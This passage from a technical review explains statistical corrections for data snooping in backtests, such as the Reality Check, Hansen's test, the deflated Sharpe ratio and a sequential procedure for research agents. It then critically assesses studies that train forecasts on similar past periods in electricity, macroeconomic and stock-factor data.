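1. Draw n dates from the backtest in blocks of random length, which keeps neighbouring forecasts together. Use the same dates for every rule.
2. Compute each rule's average advantage on these dates, f̄ₖ*, and subtract f̄ₖ. Every rule now has a true advantage of zero.
3. Take the maximum over the rules, V* = max √n(f̄ₖ* − f̄ₖ).
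4. Repeat this 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of V* values that exceed V.

White tried the Reality Check on daily returns of the S&P 500. He compared the 3,654 regressions that use exactly three of 29 technical indicators with a benchmark regression that had only a constant. Over 758 days, the best model predicted the direction of the market 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was tested as if it were the only model, but 0.20 under the Reality Check, which accounts for all the models tried. When the models were judged by squared error instead, the p-value rose from 0.11 to 0.37.

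The usual rough correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of models, would have given the direction forecasts a p-value of 1, the maximum. The Reality Check is less severe because its bootstrap preserves the correlation between models, so adding a model that resembles earlier ones hardly raises the p-value.

The test's result depends on which rules are in the set. The lecture slides *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* (2014) reproduce results by Sullivan, Timmermann and White for trading rules on the Dow Jones index. For 1987–1996, the best rule in a small set from an earlier study returned 8.6% a year, with a Reality Check p-value of 0.15. The best of a larger set of 7,846 rules returned 14.4% a year, but its p-value was 0.34, compared with 0.004 when that rule was tested alone.

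### Hansen's test

The Reality Check has a weakness that the econometrician Peter Reinhard Hansen addressed in 2005 with a test of superior predictive ability. A rule with very erratic results can produce large values of V* and so hide a better, steadier rule. Hansen divides each average by its standard error:

$$T=\max\!\left(\max_k \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar f_k}{\hat\omega_k},\,0\right).$$

Hansen's example compares two independent rules with a benchmark. The first rule has a true advantage of two standard errors. The second is no better than the benchmark, and its average is twice as noisy as the first rule's. Dividing each average by its standard error raises the chance of detecting the first rule's advantage from about 15% to 53%.

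Hansen also changed step 2 of the bootstrap. The Reality Check treats every rule as if it were as good as the benchmark, so adding hopeless rules raises the threshold. Hansen's version leaves a rule's poor average in place if

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar f_k}{\hat\omega_k}\le-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}.$$

For 200 forecasts, this means rules at least 1.8 standard errors worse than the benchmark. They then rarely produce the maximum.

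The slides include Hansen's simulations with 1,000 models and 200 forecasts. In one setting with a single good model, the Reality Check detected that model 72% of the time when the others matched the benchmark, but only 0.5% of the time when many were much worse. Hansen's test detected it 94% and 96% of the time in the same two cases. Most of the improvement came from dividing by the standard error.

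Chiu, Chiang and Kuo (2018), in *Predicative Ability of Similarity-based Futures Trading Strategies*, applied Hansen's test to similarity searches in 19 futures markets. Their rules weighted each past day by e^(−d), where d is the distance between that day's technical indicators and today's. Each rule was to buy if the weighted average of past returns was positive and sell if it was negative. Combinations of indicators and archive lengths gave up to 141,380 rules per market.

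The best daily rule was significant at the 10% level in ten markets, when chance alone would produce about two. Chiu and colleagues also picked the best rule in the first half of the data, where it was significant in eight markets. In four of those, it also made significant profits in the second half, which is better than chance, but in the other four it did not.

The results for weekly trades are harder to believe. The best rule was significant in six markets when positions closed at the end of the week, and in all 19 when they closed in equal parts over the week. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the lower volatility of gradual exits explains the difference. Perhaps it does, but a jump this large is also a reason to check the program, because Hansen's test corrects only for selection and would not detect look-ahead leakage or an error in calculating the returns.

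### Which settings are still in the running?

An analyst may have no natural benchmark and simply want to know which settings could be the best. The model confidence set starts with all of them and removes the worst one at a time. If L̄ᵢ is the average loss of setting i, the slides give one version of the statistic as

$$T_R=\max_{i,j}\frac{|\bar L_i-\bar L_j|}{\hat\sigma_{ij}},$$

where σ̂ᵢⱼ is the standard error of the difference. The bootstrap again draws the same dates for every setting and subtracts the original averages, so that all settings become equally good. If the real statistic is larger than 95% of the bootstrap values, the procedure removes the setting that does worst against some other setting, relative to the standard error. It then tests those that remain.

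Suppose there are eight settings, and successive tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07. The procedure removes four settings and stops at the fifth test, where the p-value is above 0.05. In large samples, the remaining set contains all the truly best settings with at least 95% probability. After a short backtest, the set may still contain nearly every setting the analyst tried, which means the data cannot distinguish between them.

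### Sharpe ratios and the number of trials

Finance has its own corrections, which work with the Sharpe ratio. Over y years, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a useless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, so the best of N independent ones has an expected ratio of E_N/√y. The minimum backtest length, which Sun and Lyuu attribute to Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu, follows from this. To keep the expected best ratio below a target SR, the backtest must last longer than

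$$y=\left(\frac{E_N}{SR}\right)^2.$$

For a target Sharpe ratio of 1, the minimum backtest length is 2.4 years after 10 trials, 6.3 years after 100 and 10.5 years after 1,000. A target of 0.5 requires four times as long. Even at the minimum length, the best of the strategies with no real skill still reaches the target by chance almost half the time, so convincing evidence requires a longer backtest.

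The deflated Sharpe ratio turns the same idea into a test. With T returns, it is

$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3SR+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right).$$

SR₀ is the best Sharpe ratio expected from K independent useless trials. It equals E_K times the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios. The denominator adjusts for skewness γ₃ and for heavy tails, which raise the kurtosis γ₄ above 3, its value for a normal distribution. A result is significant at the 5% level if the value is above 0.95.

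Sebastian and Gebbie (2019), in *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets*, applied the deflated Sharpe ratio to a strategy that gives more weight to past months when inflation, exchange rates and other indicators resembled the present. From 2003 to 2017, the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio was 0.32, against 0.08 for an equally weighted portfolio and 0.16 for a conventional optimised one. They tried 2,304 settings, which a clustering program reduced to nine effectively independent trials. The strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.09, below the SR₀ of 0.11, the highest Sharpe ratio expected by chance from nine trials. Over 179 months, this gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.40.

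The 40% is one minus a p-value, so the p-value is 0.60, and the strategy did slightly worse than the best of nine useless strategies would be expected to do. Sebastian and Gebbie misread the 40% as the chance that the true ratio is above zero.

The deflated ratio depends heavily on the number of trials. If the spread between trials were the same and returns were normally distributed, it would be about 0.89 for a single trial and 0.01 for 2,304 independent ones. It would also fall if a clustering method found 20 groups instead of nine, or if the count included settings that the analyst tried and forgot. The record is also too short to be conclusive. Sebastian and Gebbie calculated that, even without a correction for multiple trials, they would need 52 years of data to show that the strategy beats equal weighting, and 117 years for the optimised portfolio.

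### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu also proposed a way to check whether choosing the best setting works at all. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the setting with the best score on one part of the data does worse than the median on the rest. To estimate it, the analyst divides the backtest into an even number of blocks and tries every way of using half the blocks for choosing and half for testing. Suppose four settings had these average returns, in per cent, in four blocks of equal length:

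| Setting | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four.

| Blocks for choosing | Best setting | Blocks for testing | Rank of that setting | Below the median? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 3, 4 | 4th | Yes |
| 1, 3 | C | 2, 4 | 1st | No |
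| 1, 4 | A | 2, 3 | 4th | Yes |
| 2, 3 | C | 1, 4 | 2nd | No |
| 2, 4 | C | 1, 3 | 1st | No |
| 3, 4 | B | 1, 2 | 4th | Yes |

The estimate is three out of six, or 50%. With 16 blocks there would be 12,870 splits. The 50% estimate applies to the procedure of choosing a setting on half the record, and is of little use for judging a particular setting. On the full record the analyst would choose C, which ranks first or second in every possible half.

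Sebastian and Gebbie's strategy had an estimated overfitting probability of only 1.5%, despite its poor deflated Sharpe ratio. The low probability means that settings that did well in one half of the data usually beat the median setting in the other half, but all of them could still be too weak to distinguish from luck. An analyst can also lower the probability by adding bad settings, which make the median easier to beat.

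They also found that, across the splits, higher Sharpe ratios in the first half went with lower ones in the second, with a slope of −0.88, and took this as a warning against seeking the best score. But the two halves always make up the same record. If the chosen settings have similar scores over the whole period, a higher score in one half implies a lower one in the other, and the slope will be close to −1 whether or not there is overfitting.

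### Tests for a search that never stops

The tests above assume that the analyst looks at the results once, after the search has ended. Many analysts keep checking and stop when the result becomes significant, and automated research agents can do the same much faster while proposing new rules. Benhamou and colleagues designed Promote, a procedure for such agents, which remains valid however often the agent checks the results.

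1. Before any test data arrive, freeze the rule and give it a share π of a lifetime budget. The shares of all rules ever tested may add up to at most 1, and abandoned rules do not return theirs.
2. After each trading day, turn the rule's return after costs into a score Y between −1 and 1.
3. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it each day by 1 + λY, where λ is a bet size fixed in advance.
4. Promote the rule if the stake ever reaches 1/(απ), where α is the accepted chance of a false promotion.

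If a rule is useless, the stake does not grow on average. By Jean Ville's theorem, the chance that it ever reaches 1/(απ) is then at most απ. Over all the rules, these chances add up to at most α. The rules may be correlated. The agent may also use old results to decide what to try next, because only later returns count as evidence.

With 24 rules, equal shares and α = 5%, the threshold is 480. Suppose Y is 1 on 55% of days and −1 on the others. With a bet of λ = 0.1, the stake then grows by about 0.5% a day and takes roughly 1,230 days to reach 480. A rule tested on its own would take about 600 days to reach its threshold of 20. Benhamou and colleagues average over five bet sizes, which avoids having to guess the best one.

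They ran two sets of 3,000 simulations in which no rule had any skill. The first used 24 fixed rules with the random signs described earlier. In the second, an agent repeatedly picked whichever random series had recently done best and started testing it. The table shows how often each procedure promoted at least one useless rule.

| Procedure | 24 fixed rules | Agent that adds rules |
|---|---|---|
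| Ordinary tests, repeated at the 5% level | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| A threshold of 20 for every rule | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| Promote | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Promote can need many years of data to detect a real gain. When Benhamou and colleagues gave one rule a true gain of 9.6% a year before costs, Promote detected it in only 7.7% of simulations, each covering more than 11 years of daily data. When the gain was 14.4%, Promote detected it in 70% of simulations, typically after about nine years.

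They also tested 24 calendar rules, such as buying in January, on real returns from January 2015 to May 2026. Promote accepted none, and the highest stake was 1.93. In 2016, repeated ordinary tests would have accepted a January rule that lost money over the full period. Only two of the 24 rules made a profit after costs, so this experiment is a weak test of how well Promote finds good rules. The guarantee covers only rules that were useless from the start, so a promoted rule may since have stopped working.

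For a similarity search, Y could be the baseline's loss minus the search's loss, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With three-month forecasts, the analyst should score only every third month, because overlapping outcomes are partly known before the next score. At λ = 0.35, the largest bet in the study, even a perfect record would take ten scores, or two and a half years, to reach the threshold of 20 for a single rule.

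## What do comparisons on real data show?

Researchers have tested training on the most similar past periods in forecasts of electricity prices, economic indicators and stock returns. These forecasts are usually more accurate than those trained on a single fixed window. The improvement is much smaller when the comparison is with an average of forecasts from several recent windows or with a better ordinary model.

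### Electricity prices

Serafin and Nitka forecast the next day's hourly prices in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024, moving the forecast date forward one day at a time. Every method fits the same regression, using at most the previous 728 days of data. The methods differ only in which days they use, how they weight them and whether they average several forecasts.

The simple versions use a fixed number of similar days, 182 or 364. The full method works as follows.

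1. Take a past day and forecast it from its k most similar earlier days, for many values of k.
2. Record the k with the smallest error on that day, and repeat this for every day in a validation period.
3. For tomorrow, make one forecast with each recorded k.
4. Average these forecasts.

Which k gives the best forecast on a single day depends a lot on luck, so the first two steps probably do more to vary the forecasts than to find the right sample size. Comparing the results with an average of forecasts over evenly spaced values of k would show whether the validation helps, but Serafin and Nitka don't report such an average.

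The table shows the root mean squared errors for Germany, in euros per megawatt-hour.

| Training data | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 728 days | 28.38 | 50.52 | 29.27 | 36.77 |
| Average over six recent windows | 23.79 | 43.82 | 23.88 | 34.77 |
| Average over all 673 recent windows of 56 to 728 days | 25.34 | 45.09 | 27.23 | 34.55 |
| 182 most similar days | 23.41 | 43.03 | 22.88 | 34.74 |
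| 364 most similar days | 25.97 | 45.21 | 23.98 | 34.94 |
| All 728 days, weighted by similarity | 26.47 | 46.48 | 24.37 | 34.22 |
| Full method | 23.27 | 41.88 | 22.64 | 34.00 |

Across the three markets, the full method had the lowest error in 11 of 12 market-years. The exception was Spain in 2023, where the six-window average was 1% better. The full method's error was about 5% to 23% lower than the two-year window's. It usually beat the best of the three benchmarks by between 1.5% and 5.5%, and the margin reached 10% only in New England in 2023.

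Serafin and Nitka conclude that averaging contributes most to the accuracy. In their results, selection alone can also achieve most of the gain. In Germany in 2021, averaging six recent windows cut the error from 28.38 to 23.79, while one regression on the 182 most similar days cut it to 23.41. Combining selection and averaging cut it to 23.27. The single regression beat the six-window average in 10 of the 12 market-years, but in Spain its error was 5% higher in 2022 and 7% higher in 2023. Adding averaging to selection protects against such bad years.

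The study does not include a regression trained on the latest 182 days, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from similarity and how much from using a smaller or more recent sample. The version that weights all 728 days by similarity isolates the effect of similarity somewhat better, because it uses the same days as the two-year benchmark. Its error was 2% to 17% lower than the benchmark's across all 12 market-years. But the distance measure includes fuel prices, which drift over time, so the most similar days may also tend to be recent.

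Hindsight may have influenced the choice of variables. An earlier version of the method did not use fuel and carbon prices. Serafin and Nitka added them because they drive electricity prices in a crisis, then tested the method on years that included the 2022 energy crisis. In Germany, the revised set of variables lowered the full method's error by 3% to 5% in three of the four years, about as much as the method's lead over the six-window average. The comparison is largely fair because the benchmarks' regressions include the same variables, but only the similarity methods also use them to choose training days.

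The regression uses fuel prices from the delivery day, but the electricity auction takes place the day before, and Serafin and Nitka don't say whether they substituted earlier prices. They also report no significance tests.

They also simulated a battery owner who buys electricity in one hour of the day and sells it in another, losing 10% on charging and 10% on discharging. The owner trades only when the forecast profit is at least 50 euros. The full method did not earn the highest total profit in any of the 12 market-years. Five other methods each earned the highest profit in at least one market-year, and the similarity-weighted regression did so most often, in four.

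In Germany in 2022, the full method's error was 17% lower than the two-year window's, but its profit was only 5% higher. One reason may be that the battery's profit depends on the difference between two prices. A forecast that is 20 euros too high for every hour of the day has a large error but leads to nearly the same trades.

### Why averaging across windows is hard to beat

If $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are forecasts of the same outcome y and $\bar f$ is their average, then

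$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_j(f_j-y)^2-\frac1n\sum_j(f_j-\bar f)^2.$$

The average forecast's squared error equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average forecast. Suppose two windows give price forecasts of 40 and 60, and the price turns out to be 55. The squared errors are 225 and 25, with a mean of 125. The spread is 100, so the average forecast of 50 has a squared error of 25.

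Averaging therefore helps most when the forecasts are individually accurate but differ from one another. The six-window benchmark combines three short windows (56, 84 and 112 days) with three long ones (714, 721 and 728 days). The short ones adapt quickly and the long ones are less noisy, so their errors often differ. Averaging all 673 windows did worse than this benchmark in nine of the 12 market-years, which suggests that combining a few very different windows is more useful than adding hundreds of similar ones.

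The change-point study by Nasiadka and colleagues separates averaging from selection more clearly. Their algorithm splits the previous 728 days at up to 12 dates where the behaviour of prices changed. It keeps the latest segment and any earlier segment whose median price falls within the central 95% of the latest segment's prices. They tested it on German prices over 736 days ending in 2020.

They also compared two ways of rescaling prices. One subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The other uses the median and a robust measure of spread, then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine,

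$$\operatorname{asinh}(x)=\ln\!\left(x+\sqrt{x^2+1}\right),$$

which is nearly linear for small values but compresses large ones, and so reduces the influence of price spikes.

| Method | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Latest 728 days, ordinary scaling | 8.29 |
| Six-window average, ordinary scaling | 8.03 |
| Nearest-neighbour method, ordinary scaling | 7.86 |
| Latest 728 days, asinh | 7.73 |
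| Selected segments, asinh | 7.60 |
| Six-window average, asinh | 7.10 |
| Average of three short windows and selected segments, asinh | 7.08 |

Changing the scaling lowered the error of the two-year window by 7%. Selecting segments lowered it by another 1.7%, while averaging six windows instead lowered it by 8%. Selection improved the forecast by only 0.2% when it already averaged several windows. Neither gain from selection was statistically significant in a Diebold-Mariano test, which compares the errors of two forecasts date by date.

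Even the plain two-year window beat the nearest-neighbour method once it used asinh. In their later study, Serafin and Nitka normalised their data but do not mention asinh. Selecting similar days and compressing extreme prices both reduce the influence of spikes on a calm day's forecast, so part of their gain from selection might disappear with better scaling. This is worth testing because their 2021–2024 data include much larger spikes.

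Nasiadka and colleagues also plotted the error for every recent window from 56 to 728 days. With asinh, the best length, known only afterwards, was 233 days, and it still did slightly worse than the selected segments. This is some evidence that selection does more than shorten the window. They based the algorithm's settings on a limited simulation study, but their basis for adding only short windows to the final average is less clear. They did so because they found that selection hardly helps for windows under a year, and they don't say on which data they found this.

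### Economic indicators

Marcellino, Kapetanios and Dendramis (2020), in *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, applied the idea to 14 monthly US series, including employment, inflation and interest rates. Their main method keeps the whole record but weights each past month by how close a single "trigger" variable was to its present value:

$$w_l=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z_n-z_l)^2}{2H^2}\right).$$

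Here $z_n$ is the trigger's current value, $z_l$ is its value in month l, and H sets how quickly the weight falls as the gap between them grows. If unemployment has risen by 0.6 points over the past quarter and H is 0.3, a month after a rise of 0.5 points gets a weight of 0.95, while a month after a fall of 0.1 points gets 0.07. A weighted regression then predicts next month's value from this month's.

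They chose H anew at each date, using only earlier forecasts. One version minimised the error over the latest 6 or 12 months. Another minimised it over the 6 or 12 past months that most resembled the present, and did slightly better in most comparisons.

Tuning on so few forecasts made the method less accurate in their simulations. They generated artificial series in which the next value depended on similar past values. With the correct setting, a similarity average had 26% less mean squared error than a first-order autoregression. When they chose the setting from the last six forecasts, its error was only 11% lower.

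On the real data, from 1980 to 2017, a similarity method had the lowest error for 10 of the 14 series, by the paper's count. The comparison included 41 similarity variants and 10 other models. If all 51 were equally likely to come first, a similarity variant would win for about 11 of the 14 series. The number expected by chance is lower than that because the variants resemble one another, but the count of wins is still weak evidence for similarity methods.

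Judging the method by a single variant is fairer. Marcellino and colleagues recommend using recent changes in the series being forecast as the trigger, and tuning on similar past months. One variant that does this had a lower mean squared error than the first-order autoregression on 12 of the 13 series for which they report it, and 7% lower on average. However, an autoregression that chose its number of lags by a standard criterion also had a 7% lower error than the first-order one, averaged over all 14 series. For employment and industrial production, the best similarity variant only matched the autoregression with chosen lags.

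The study includes a good recency baseline, a version of the same regression that weights past months by age. This version beat the first-order autoregression on only two of the 14 series. So for these data, weighting months by similarity worked better than weighting them by recency, although both were compared with simple models that weighted all the data equally.

The best similarity variant was significantly better than the benchmark for 5 of the 14 series over the full period. In recessions the gains were larger for employment, unemployment and industrial production, but only one of the best variants was significantly better, because recessions provide few months to test on. Adding a moving-average term, which lets past forecast errors affect the next forecast, raised the number of significant improvements to nine for both periods. The model confidence set, used to allow for the number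 of models, gave inconclusive results.

They took the data from a public database and don't mention restoring the figures as first published, so later revisions may have helped all the models. Results were even less favourable in an older comparison they cite, in which Diebold and Nason tested a related nearest-neighbour regression on ten dollar exchange rates in 1990 and found no gain out of sample.

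### Stock returns after similar months

Mulliner, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Regimes*, used similar past months to trade six stock-market factors between 1985 and 2024. A factor is a standard portfolio, such as one that buys cheap stocks and sells expensive ones.

According to LeCompte, in *History Rhymes Premium?*, the search compares seven variables:

- the S&P 500 index
- the gap between ten-year and three-month US interest rates
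- the oil price
- the copper price
- the three-month interest rate
- expected stock market volatility
- the correlation between stocks and bonds

For each variable, Mulliner and colleagues take the change over 12 months, divide it by its standard deviation over ten years and cap the result at three in either direction. They then compute the Euclidean distance between the present month and each earlier one. If a factor's average return after the closest 20% of months was positive, the strategy buys the factor for the next month. Otherwise, it shorts the factor.

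This strategy made money, but holding all six factors the whole time did slightly better over the full period, with larger losses in crises. The widely quoted Sharpe ratio of 0.82 is for a different portfolio, which follows the signals from the most similar months and bets against those from the least similar ones. When both groups of months give the same signal for a factor, the positions cancel, so this portfolio trades a factor only when the signals differ. Its returns had a correlation of 0.37 with those from holding all six factors, and its alpha was three standard errors from zero. LeCompte notes that the Sharpe ratio is before trading costs.

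The "similar" months make up a fifth of the archive, so they can't all be close matches. Alpha Architect, an investment research site, reports that the highest correlation between any two of the variables is 0.33, so the search has nearly seven dimensions. If the past months were spread evenly around the present one, the closest fifth would extend to 0.2^(1/7), or 79%, of the distance to the farthest month. The strategy is therefore closer to a broad division of history than to a search for close precedents.

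In *Regimes, systematic models and the power of prediction*, a summary published by the investment firm Man Group, Mulliner, Harvey and colleagues (2025) explain that they leave out the latest 36 months to avoid "loading up on momentum". This wide exclusion zone keeps past 12-month changes from overlapping with the present ones and makes it unlikely that the strategy just repeats the factors' recent returns.

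The summary also lists the choices an analyst must make:

- which variables to use
- how to express each one, for example as a change over 12 months
- how similar a month must be to count
- how long to measure returns after each similar month
- how to weight the variables

Even three options for each of the five choices would give 243 combinations. The summary does not give the number the researchers tried. It uses the closest 15% of months to illustrate the financial crisis and the closest 20% in the trading test.

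Selection among settings is unlikely to explain the whole result. It would take about 450 independent useless strategies for the best one to show, on average, an alpha three standard errors above zero. Variants of one search are far from independent, so it would take even more of them.

The choice of variables is a bigger concern. In a footnote to the summary, Mulliner and colleagues say they chose the seven after a systematic process to find the most important drivers of equity returns. Barnes, in *Man Group quants qualify today's economic regime*, writes that they selected the variables to avoid look-ahead bias. Both can be true if the process used only data from before each forecast date, but the footnote gives no dates. If the process used returns from the test period, the backtest contains hindsight that neither the exclusion zone nor the moving ten-year scaling would remove. Returns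 since the paper first appeared in March 2025 could provide a forward test.

### Choosing the model and the window together

In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) also adapt the training data to current conditions, but they do so by choosing how far back a recent window should go. Their evidence therefore concerns adaptive windows in general and does not test selecting periods by similarity.

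They argue that the window length and the complexity of the model should be chosen together. In one of their examples, the true relationship is a straight line whose slope changes by η each period, plus a small curve of size γ. Leaving out constant factors, the error bounds for a window of k periods are

$$\text{straight line: }\gamma^2+\frac1k+k\eta,\qquad \text{flexible model: }k^{-2/3}+k\eta.$$

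The straight line misses the curve, which adds γ² to its error. The flexible model can fit the curve but needs more data. Both become less accurate as the window extends further back to include outdated data.

Suppose γ² is 0.01. If the slope changes by 0.0001 each period, the best window is about 100 periods for the straight line and 200 for the flexible model. The bounds are then 0.030 and 0.049, so the straight line is better. If the slope changes a hundred times more slowly, the best windows are about 1,000 and 3,100 periods, and the bounds are 0.012 and 0.008, so the flexible model is better.

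Capponi and colleagues turn this into a procedure that compares models in pairs on past data and eliminates the worse one. It chooses a separate look-back period for each comparison. They applied it to the returns of 17 US industries from January 1990 to November 2016. The out-of-sample R², measured against a forecast of zero, was 0.049. That is 14% higher than for the best fixed window, whose R² was therefore about 0.043. They chose that window with hindsight, based on its results in the test itself, so the comparison favoured it.

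The largest advantage came in the 1990 recession, when R² was 0.027, against 0.009 for the best fixed window. In 2001 it was 0.125 against 0.117, and in the 2008 crisis 0.041 against 0.039. These figures are based on few independent observations, because the three recessions lasted about three years in total and the 17 industries tend to rise and fall together.

The monthly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the forecasts rose from 0.30 to 0.33. Over 323 months, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.056. The difference of 0.03 would be significant at the 5% level only if the returns of the two portfolios had a correlation of about 0.96 or more. Two portfolios of the same industries could be that closely correlated, but luck could plausibly explain a gain this small.

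### Choosing windows for a foundation model

*TFMAdapter* (Dange and Sarawagi, 2025) compares window choices for a method that adds outside information, such as weather or expected electricity demand, to forecasts from foundation models. The method needs examples of how the foundation model behaves on the series being forecast. To save computation, it runs the model on only three past windows and trains a small regression to imitate the model's forecasts for the rest of the history. A second model combines these imitated forecasts with the outside information.

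One study compared three ways to pick the windows: the latest three, three at random, and the three with the lowest, median and highest average values. The final accuracy was similar for all three across 13 datasets and three foundation models, with the latest windows doing marginally better. Choosing windows by average value gave the imitations closest to the true values but didn't improve the final forecasts.

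None of these choices is based on similarity to the present, so the result is weak evidence about similarity itself. The choice of windows also has limited room to affect the result. In the hourly datasets, the history is 672 values and each window covers 24, so there are at most 28 non-overlapping windows, all from the past four weeks. The second model also trains on the whole history, whichever windows the first one uses. The design is still worth copying because it includes both a recency baseline and random windows as a placebo.

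### Safeguards used in each study

The table compares the safeguards. For Mulliner and colleagues, it refers to their published summary.

| Study | Baseline using recent data | Only earlier data used | How the settings were chosen | Test against chance | Allowance for many variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serafin and Nitka | Yes, but no single window of 182 or 364 days | Yes, but timing of fuel prices unreported | On earlier days in the full method, by hand in the simple versions | Unreported | Unreported |
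| Nasiadka and colleagues | Yes, every length from 56 to 728 days | Yes | From a limited simulation study | Yes, gain from selection not significant | Unreported |
| Marcellino and colleagues | Yes, the same regression weighted by age | Yes, but use of first-published figures unreported | H on earlier forecasts, trigger variables compared over the test period | Yes, significant for 5 of 14 series | Model confidence set, inconclusive |
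| Mulliner and colleagues | None in the summary, but the latest 36 months are excluded | Yes for the search, dates for choosing the variables not given | Variables by a systematic process, other settings not explained | Yes, alpha three standard errors from zero | None in the summary |
| Capponi and colleagues | Yes, fixed windows of several lengths | Yes | On earlier data, as part of the procedure | None quoted with the 14% gain | The procedure repeats its choice over time, so the score includes it |
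| Dange and Sarawagi | Yes, the latest three windows | Yes | On the last part of each history | Random windows as a placebo, significance unreported | Unreported |
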